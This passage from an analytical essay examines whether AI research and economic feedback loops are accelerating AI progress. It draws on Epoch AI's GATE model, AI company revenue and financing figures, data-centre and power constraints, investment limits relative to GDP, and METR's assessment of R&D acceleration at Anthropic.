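Davidson and colleagues fix the investment rates and, in their calibration, the automation shares. Epoch AI's model, described in *GATE* (2025), lets both change. In it, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary machines. The planner adjusts this split over time to maximize the value people get from consumption over the whole period, so investment rises when AI is expected to bring large future gains.

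In GATE, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. Suppose AI can do 10 per cent of tasks until training reaches 10^27 effective calculations, and all of them at 10^33. Each ten-fold increase between those points then automates another 15 per cent of all tasks. The planner must divide compute between training, which increases the number of tasks AI can do, and inference, which runs more AI workers on the tasks it can already do. More inference per task can make up for a smaller training run, but only up to a limit.

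Several features slow the planner down:

- Rapid expansion raises the cost of chips. A new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production, and its specialised equipment is also hard to supply quickly.
- Chips lose about 30 per cent of their value or usefulness each year, so the planner has to replace almost a third of the stock just to keep it constant.
- Better hardware helps only when the planner buys new chips, while better software improves every chip at once.
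- Software, hardware and the Earth's ability to absorb waste heat all have upper limits.

Under GATE's formula, expansion costs can rise steeply. With illustrative settings (an exponent of 3 and a scale factor of 1), adding 10 per cent to the stock of chips in a year costs about 10 per cent more per chip than the normal price. Doubling the stock in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip, and quadrupling it costs seven times.

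Fast depreciation also weakens Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation of growth without new technology, because they assume that AI workers and machines wear out at far less than 30 per cent a year. If both wore out at 30 per cent, the economy would have to save 40 per cent of its output instead of 20 to grow as fast.

GATE includes bottlenecks between tasks, and its default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. The next table uses that value to show how far unlimited AI labour could raise the economy's total labour input, compared with an economy in which people do everything.

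| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum if people move to other tasks | Maximum if they cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

If the level of automation stayed fixed, growth from extra AI labour would run into one of these ceilings. But investment in training keeps raising the ceiling, by more with each step. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that economic growth in the default simulation can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires AI to be able to do about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

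Potlogea and Ho then added three pessimistic assumptions to the model: developers do not receive all the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and people cannot move to new tasks. With all three, growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and it became explosive at around full automation.

GATE's predictions about investment are much less believable. In the default simulation, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. Davidson and colleagues assume a rate close to this for hardware alone. The model's planner invests so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce value on a similar scale. Potlogea and Ho contrast the $25 trillion with OpenAI's Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres.

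In the default simulation, the world economy also grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They draw general lessons from GATE and do not treat its numbers as forecasts.

Part of the gap between the model's predicted investment and actual investment remains unexplained. AI companies may expect to keep only a small part of the value they create, but including this in the model hardly changes predicted investment in 2025. Uncertainty about how much AI will be able to do has a larger effect. Together, the two changes reduce predicted investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, still far above the actual level. Real investors may also expect regulation or heavy taxes, or the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

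GATE can't show whether the economic loop matters more than the software loop, because it doesn't model AI researchers improving software on a fixed stock of chips. Software in GATE improves when the planner spends more on research, so a gain of several orders of magnitude in one year would require the economy to grow by more than 1,000 per cent. GATE also leaves out data, which makes growth look too easy, and productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes it look too hard.

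The economic loop can run more slowly with real investors than with the planner. In the default simulation, the planner knows how much compute full automation will take, so it can spend heavily years before the gains appear. Investors who doubt those gains will wait for evidence, such as rising revenue. Each round of the loop then includes the time it takes to build a better model, sell it, and persuade someone to pay for the next set of chips.

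## Whether money is turning into compute fast enough

Investors who want evidence before they pay for more chips can look first at what customers already pay for AI. The loop then depends on who provides the rest of the money and how quickly chip makers and builders can turn it into working data centres.

### What AI companies earn

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of frontier AI developers' revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the two companies' annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

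| Date | Combined annualized revenue | Yearly rate of growth until the next date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 7.5-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | |

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts gives a similar count of $100 billion by July. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. But the totals mix two ways of counting. When a customer buys AI through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, while OpenAI books only the share it receives.

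Revenue growth has slowed since the spring. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 per cent to $17 billion between July and September, after rising by 144 per cent in the previous quarter. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion in the same months, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year.

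OpenAI has since fallen behind its plans. The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) quotes the Guardian as saying OpenAI has struggled to increase sales since September. OpenAI's shortfall may only mean that customers prefer a competitor, so it is weaker evidence of demand for AI than the combined figure would be.

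Revenue can grow because models improve or because more people start using existing models. Only growth that comes from better models belongs to the feedback loop. You and Bye consider whether the 2026 surge came from coding agents becoming good enough to be widely useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue similarly surged after ChatGPT's launch, growing more than tenfold in one year but only threefold in the next. Revenue will keep rising with progress if every large step in capability opens a new market. But if customers are mostly catching up with what AI could do a year ago, dividing revenue growth by capability growth overstates the strength of the loop.

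### Value that companies don't collect

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, which estimates that the value users get from AI chatbots beyond the price they pay is substantially larger than the companies' revenue. The study used online choice experiments to find out how much money people would want in return for giving up the chatbots.

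The companies can't spend that extra value on chips unless they find a way to charge for it, and competition makes this harder. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third. According to Nolan, it would have risen by about $600 million more without price cuts and discounts, so lower prices reduced the increase by about a tenth.

Across the economy, AI's capabilities still seem to have little effect on income. Cunningham and colleagues also cite *Firm Data on AI* (2026), in which Ivan Yotzov and others surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

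These answers are consistent with record revenue, because a hundred billion dollars is about a thousandth of world output, and the executives were describing years when AI companies sold much less than they do now.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

So far, C has stood for AI's ability both to do research and to earn money. Cunningham and colleagues split C in two to describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves mainly at checkable work. They distinguish narrow capability, C₁, which is the ability to improve algorithms, from broad capability, C₂, which is the ability to do the work that raises economic output. The core feedback loop needs only C₁, so research could accelerate without income doing the same.

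For broad capability to accelerate as well, the gains from better algorithms must keep reaching it. The condition is:

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) + change in ε(C₂,A) > 1

The last term is the percentage change in ε(C₂,A) when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. It is negative if each improvement in algorithms raises broad capability less than the one before, for example because the required data is scarce.

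Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and the last is −0.3. Each time algorithms become twice as efficient, their growth rate rises by 15 per cent, but the growth rate of broad capability falls by 7 per cent because the total is only 0.9. An AI company in this position would see its research speed up while its products improved more and more slowly.

Some recent evidence fits this description. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead its capabilities index.

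This division is a strong simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Checkable work includes most programming, and programming is what customers have been paying for in 2026. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, or roughly $600 billion a year, so AI companies could grow several-fold on coding alone. A narrow system might also discover something that makes AI broadly better, such as a method that lets models learn from very few examples while in use, but it may never find such a method if it is good only at measurable improvements.

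### Who pays for the chips

Revenue is only one source of money for compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories get most of the money they spend from investors, and suggest reading Y as a laboratory's budget to include it. The elasticity ε(Y,C) then measures how much more money a better model brings in from customers, shareholders and lenders together.

The two leading companies now differ widely in how much of their costs their revenue covers. OpenAI made an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so its costs were about twice its revenue. Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and revenue of $17 billion, so its revenue covered nearly all of its costs.

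Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It blames the return to a loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term contracts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than half of its operating expenses.

Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money.

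Five large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They can pay for much of it with money from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, but they also increasingly borrow. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

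Hyperscalers also have obligations beyond their bonds. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank puts their total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. That figure covers existing debt and obligations that don't appear as debt in the companies' accounts, such as leases, purchase commitments and guarantees.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when a supplier funds its own customer. If a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products, the chip maker's sales rise even though no user has paid for anything. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in a talk summarised in TBPN Digest's *Tomasz Tunguz*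 (2025), compares the AI boom with Lucent and Nortel, telephone equipment makers that funded their customers and collapsed when outside demand ran out.

Heavy borrowing can also slow the loop even without a crisis. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be raising interest rates around the world. If so, further borrowing costs more for AI companies and everyone else.

### A loop that runs on expectations

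Investors can start the economic loop before customers do. In October 2025, Thompson's *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop* reported that companies were expected to invest more than $500 billion in AI in each of the next two years, while American consumers spent $12 billion a year on AI services. A company limited to its own income could never have built on that scale. Less than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of more than $100 billion, earned mostly using chips ordered before that revenue existed.

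Because this funding depends on expectations, it can stop while revenue is still growing. A common formula values a company at its yearly profit divided by the gap between the return investors want and the growth they expect. If they want a 10 per cent return and expect 6 per cent growth, they pay 25 times yearly profit. If they lower their growth expectation to 4 per cent, they pay about 17 times. The company is then worth a third less and can raise less money for chips, even though this year's profit is the same.

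Something similar happened on 4 December 2026, when Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 8 per cent after news that OpenAI was missing its targets, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was lower than the company had planned, but it had not fallen. The comparison isn't perfect, because a report that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing came out at the same time.

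The revenue needed to justify the investment is also uncertain. In a panel discussion at the Milken Institute (2026), Matthieu Courtecuisse put AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion and said it would take $5 trillion of revenue to justify it. He did not explain the $5 trillion figure, and a simple calculation gives a lower one. If equipment lasts four years and investors want a 10 per cent return, $1 trillion of it has to earn about $315 billion a year after running costs. If the world invested $1 trillion every year, four years' worth of equipment would be in use, and it would have to earn about $1.3 trillion a year.

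Present revenue is far below even that. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Azeem Azhar of the research firm Exponential View estimates that spending on generative AI outside China reached an annualized $175 billion in June 2026. His figure includes what AI laboratories pay cloud companies for training, which investors partly fund. The comparison is somewhat too harsh, because hyperscalers also use their chips to improve their own advertising and search. But revenue would have to grow several-fold to justify investing at the present rate, and further if investment keeps rising.

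If outside investment stopped, the loop would continue only as fast as revenue allowed. Based on third-quarter figures, OpenAI would have to halve its costs, while Anthropic would have to cut very little. Existing chips would keep running, but they lose value quickly. The writer Paul Kedrosky, quoted by Willison (2025), contrasts the chips with railways, which were still useful a century after their investors had lost money.

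### From spending to chips

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. An October 2026 estimate of what Epoch AI calls new capacity gives a doubling time of nine months, or 2.5-fold growth a year.

The two figures conflict less than they appear to. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, the older trend was also based on the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. But the older trend covers the years since 2022, while the newer one starts in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth was about six-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the success of ChatGPT, so including that year raises the average. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause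 before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of chips will eventually grow at the same rate.

Leading AI companies are increasing their spending faster than that. Epoch AI finds that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Unless the prices they pay keep rising, their share of the world's chips must be growing, which can't continue for long. If the two companies now used a fifth of all AI chips and increased their use 3.5-fold a year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold, they would need every chip in the world in less than five years.

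Higher prices are the other possibility. If buyers spend three times as much and receive only 2.5 times as many chips, the average price rises by 20 per cent, and part of the money goes to the sellers' profits instead of to more compute. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and in such a market one would expect buyers to pay a premium for compute at short notice, as Anthropic does.

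Supply responds slowly because a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. Money that AI companies earned in 2026 can therefore bring new factories into production only from about 2028. Until then, it mostly buys a larger share of what existing factories make, or pays for those factories to make better chips. If revenue triples every year, it grows nine-fold in two years. To keep up, chip makers would have to build today for nine times the current demand, and they would be left with idle factories if the growth stopped.

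Better chips can help a lot. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by about 65 per cent. The rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful designs.

A chip running an AI agent spends much of its time moving data between its memory and its processor, so its calculation speed alone is a poor measure of how many agents it can run. Epoch AI created an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. On this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference compute (K) may therefore be growing faster than compute for experiments (E) or training (T). If so, the number of AI researchers would grow faster than the number of experiments they can run.

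### Power, sites and local opposition

Chips need buildings and electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers and finds that the cost and power needs of the leading ones doubled every year between 2019 and early 2025. xAI's Colossus, the largest in March 2025, used as much power as 250,000 households.

The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity doubles every ten months. These rates imply that each watt provides about 1.4 times as much computing every year. More efficient chips therefore reduce the need for power stations, but the largest site still needs 2.3 times as much electricity each year. Epoch AI calculated that in January 2026 AI data centres already had a combined power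 capacity comparable to New York State's peak use.

Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a JP Morgan projection that companies will build 122 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2030. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, that comes to $3.9 trillion, or an average of nearly $800 billion a year. This is less than Courtecuisse's figure for 2026, so the projection leaves no room for investment to keep growing.

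Local opposition is another obstacle. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, that would build about 2.7 gigawatts, or 2 per cent of what JP Morgan expects companies to build by 2030. Developers can also move a cancelled project elsewhere, so opposition has so far delayed capacity more than it has reduced it.

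Opposition to data centres is growing, however. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. According to the news organisation Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes bind only the places that held them, but they give politicians elsewhere a reason to refuse permission. If opposition spread, developers would have to build where they were welcome instead of where they could get power soonest.

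### Running out of GDP

Even with enough factories, power and towns willing to host data centres, AI investment can't outgrow the economy forever. The economist Basil Halperin, one of Davidson's co-authors, argues this in *Running Out of GDP*, which Cunningham and colleagues listed as forthcoming in September 2026. As they summarise it, productivity may not grow fast enough to support ever-larger investment in AI research. AI progress has depended on spending that grows much faster than output, and that spending can't keep taking a larger share of output indefinitely.

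A rough calculation shows how soon that could be. It needs only the present share of output and two growth rates:

years until the target = ln(target share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(growth of investment ÷ growth of output)

Epoch AI put American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 per cent of output in the first quarter of 2026. If investment doubles every year and output grows by 5 per cent a year, including inflation, the share will reach 5 per cent in about two years (ln(5 ÷ 1.4) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.05) ≈ 1.98).

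The table also gives dates for a second starting point, Courtecuisse's $1 trillion for 2026. This appears to be a worldwide figure, so comparing it with American output gives dates that are too early. *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* (Klein, 2025) put the American economy at $30 trillion in August 2025, or about $31.5 trillion in 2026 at the same 5 per cent growth.

| Yearly growth of AI investment | 5% of US output, from 1.4% | 10% of US output, from 1.4% | 5% of US output, from $1 trillion | 10% of US output, from $1 trillion |
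|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Autumn 2029 | Summer 2031 | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2029 |
| 2-fold | Early 2028 | Early 2029 | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 3-fold | Spring 2027 | End of 2027 | End of 2026 | Summer 2027 |

Doubling every year is probably closest to the recent pace. Hyperscalers' AI bonds more than doubled in 2026, and the cost of leading supercomputers had doubled every year before that. Tunguz put the share at just over 1 per cent in October 2025. Growth from there to 1.4 per cent by early 2026 would be faster than doubling every year, but the two estimates may not cover the same spending.

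Past investment booms suggest that 5 per cent of output would be very high. Kedrosky estimated in July 2025 that spending on AI data centres, as a share of output, was about a fifth of American railway spending at its peak. If the AI share was then about 1 per cent, the railway peak was about 5 per cent. Foreign investors and customers could pay part of the cost, but world output is almost four times American output, so measuring the $1 trillion against it would delay the dates in the doubling row by only about two years.

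Compute would keep growing after the share levelled off, but much more slowly. In recent years, the compute used to train frontier models has grown five-fold a year while its cost has grown 3.5-fold, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. If spending grew only as fast as output, training compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of five-fold. That slowdown would delay AI progress by years unless better algorithms made up for it.

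The usual reply is that AI may speed up economic growth, and since the limit is a share of the economy, spending on chips could then grow faster too. With output growing by 30 per cent a year, training compute could grow about 1.9-fold a year at a constant share, which is still far below five-fold. For AI investment to keep doubling every year without taking a larger share, the whole economy would have to double every year.

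A revenue extrapolation by You and Bye, which they admit is very naive, leads to the same two possibilities. Either AI revenue stops tripling every year within about six years, or AI changes the whole economy.

For this reply to work, output has to rise because of what AI does once data centres are running, and the data can't yet show that. Klein estimates that American output in the second quarter of 2025 was 0.2 to 0.3 per cent higher than it would have been if spending on data centres and computer equipment had followed its earlier trend. But building a data centre counts as output whether or not anybody finds a use for it, so this gain would disappear if the building stopped.

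Official statistics may also miss some of what AI produces. A paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI argues that the AI sector seems to grow slowly in money terms while its real capacity more than doubles every year. Falling prices can explain the difference, and they make customers better off, but they do less to ease the limit on investment, because AI companies have to pay chip makers and power companies out of actual income.

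The reply therefore depends on timing. If investment keeps doubling, it will reach 5 to 10 per cent of American output between 2027 and 2029. AI would have to be raising growth across the economy by then, but the executives in Yotzov's survey expected it to add less than 1 per cent to their firms' output over three years. They may well be too cautious, as forecasters of AI revenue were. But if the executives are right, investors will have to slow down before the economic loop can pay for itself.

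## How strong the combined loops are today

The stronger the core feedback loop is, the less AI progress depends on ever-larger investment. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength by putting numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and define C as e raised to a model's score, so each extra point raises C by the same proportion. Past models scored about 15 points higher for each tenfold increase in training compute, so ε(C,T) is 15 ÷ ln 10, or about 6.5. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute, so ε(C,A) is also 6.5.

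The product exceeds one if ε(R,C) is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. To meet this condition, a model that scores one point higher has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The 15 per cent is also roughly how much extra research effort each point has required so far. Tripling algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3), took a tripling of research effort. The loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least as much as the next point requires.

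To estimate what a point gives back, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. A year later, Anthropic's researchers said they produced about four times as much with AI. Spread evenly over 16 points, the gain per point is:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087

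That is about 9 per cent, so the core loop's strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself yet. Researchers would have had to become about 12 times as productive (e^(16 ÷ 6.5)) over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

### How far to trust the numbers

The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR (2026) reviewed a similar staff survey in an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people judge their own productivity badly. The calculation also combines two models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points lead up to Opus 4.8.

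Even an accurate figure would measure people's output, and people are only one input to research. Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55, so a fourfold gain in output raises research effort 2.1-fold, or just under 5 per cent per point. With the same weight, Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain gives about 3 per cent per point.

Spending provides a separate check, because ε(R,C) should also equal γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, a gain of 9 per cent per point would require a share of 30 to 60 per cent, and reaching the threshold would require at least 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues assume the share is still low. So either 9 per cent is too high or the estimates of γ, which date from 2023, are too low for today's coding agents.

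The return to research is uncertain too. If algorithms improve ten-fold a year, as Ho has guessed, instead of three-fold, the return is 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent, so the core loop would already be strong enough.

But ten-fold progress doesn't fit with an ε(C,A) of 6.5. Training compute has grown about five-fold a year, so effective compute would have grown 50-fold a year, and scores should have risen by 25 points a year (6.5 × ln 50). The best score has risen by only 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Matching that rate requires an ε(C,A) of about 3.6, which brings the threshold back up to 13 per cent. The same adjustment with three-fold progress gives 19 per cent. The threshold therefore stays fairly close to 15 per cent as long as the inputs are consistent with past scores.

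The threshold could be much higher if better algorithms depend on larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that algorithms improve about 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If progress on a fixed supply of compute were that slow, the return to research would be 0.37 and the threshold would be 42 per cent.

The loop may be stronger today than the 9 per cent average indicates, because much of the gain seems to have come near the end of the period. Anthropic's staff reported a twofold gain with Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview a few weeks later. If fewer than about 4.5 points separate the two models, the second doubling was a gain of more than 15 per cent per point, though only in people's output.

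AI can also improve the software that runs trained models, so the same chips support more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop whose strength adds to that of the core loop. They judge it weak today because the agents in METR's NanoGPT test gained little from spending beyond a few thousand dollars.

### Adding the economic loops

A core loop of 0.59 is only 0.41 short of 1. In Cunningham and colleagues' full condition, the missing 0.41 can come through two channels: extra output pays for training compute and data, and it pays for research compute. They have not estimated either channel, so the example below uses invented numbers. Y is an AI company's budget, and one more point on the index raises it by 5 per cent. Compute has 60 per cent of the weight in research effort, and the example leaves out data.

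| Channel | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Core feedback loop | 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 | 0.585 |
| Larger budget pays for training compute | 0.05 × 6.5 | 0.325 |
| Larger budget pays for research compute | 1 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 6.5 | 0.195 |
| Total | | 1.105 |

The core loop is below one on its own, but the combined total is above one. The total stays above one as long as each point raises the budget by at least 4 per cent. If each point adds only 5 per cent to research effort instead of 9, that threshold rises to about 6.5 per cent.

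Spending records suggest that such figures are possible. OpenAI and Anthropic increase their compute spending three- to fourfold a year while the best score rises by 14 points, so spending grows by 8 to 10 per cent per point. Better models account for at most that much growth, because budgets also grow when customers start using what older models could already do, or when investors become more hopeful.

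The condition also assumes that a company with 5 per cent more money adds 5 per cent more compute. If higher chip prices absorb a third of the extra money, the two economic channels shrink from 0.52 to 0.35, and the total falls to 0.93.

For the economy as a whole, the same channels are negligible so far. Executives in Yotzov's survey expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over three years. At 14 points a year, that is about 0.02 per cent per point, so the economic channels would add only 0.002 to the total. AI companies can have a strong economic loop today because their share of the world's money and chips is growing, but it can't grow for ever.

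### Strength and speed

Like the formula for AI workers, this condition leaves out how long each loop takes to complete a round.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes this delay. Its measure of strength is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

reproduction number = share of the gain that survives × possible gain ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

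A more capable AI could speed up research, but only part of that possible gain is realised, because some of AI's work fails review, waits for experiments or never gets into the next model. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each point of AI capability speeds up research by 9 per cent and the next point takes 15 per cent more research, so the ratio of the two is about 0.6.

If the number is above one, a small gain in capability grows from one generation of models to the next. However much money and compute go into research, it cannot grow faster than this:

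maximum growth rate = ln(reproduction number) ÷ delay

With a total of 1.1 and a six-month delay, a small gain takes at least 3.6 years to double. With the two-year delay of a chip factory, it takes at least 14.5 years. A total just above one, as in the example with invented numbers, would therefore look like ordinary growth for a long time. With a total of 2 and a six-month delay, the gain could double every six months.

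The number can be above one for a whole industry even when it is below one for each company. If two laboratories each have a number of 0.6, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's discoveries, their combined number is 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration may already include some of this exchange, because it uses industry-wide growth rates.

A loop with a strength below one can still speed up progress a great deal. Suppose staff and chips keep growing as they did before AI began to help. Each gain then leads to another that is 0.59 times as large, which leads to a third, and so on. The long-run rate of progress is:

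rate with the loop = rate without it ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

With a strength of 0.59, progress eventually becomes 2.4 times as fast and then stops accelerating. With a strength of 0.5 it becomes twice as fast, and with 0.8, five times as fast. The speed of AI improvement alone therefore doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that before this assessment, most details about AI's role in its own development had come from the companies themselves.

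METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's models still cannot contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

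The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The lower all-developer figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, and the best models score close to full marks on many of them.

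Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the quantities needed to evaluate Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

Anthropic's public statement was more cautious than its private one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that the speed-up exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but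 found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A loop below the threshold would produce roughly a near-doubling. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. A loop with a strength of 0.42 would have that effect in the long run. The ends of METR's confidence interval correspond to strengths of about 0.3 and 0.6, a range that just includes Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.59.

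However, this calculation assumes that the speed-up has finished. If it is still building, the loop is stronger than calculated, and its strength may be above one. One year of scores is not enough to settle this, because progress accelerates at first whether the loop's strength is above or below one.

Progress has sped up more, and sooner, than forecasters expected. In a 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. A doubled rate of progress on the index corresponds to a doubled growth rate of effective compute, so by METR's estimate Anthropic was about halfway to that tripling by October 2026.

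### How much faster researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if overall progress has doubled.

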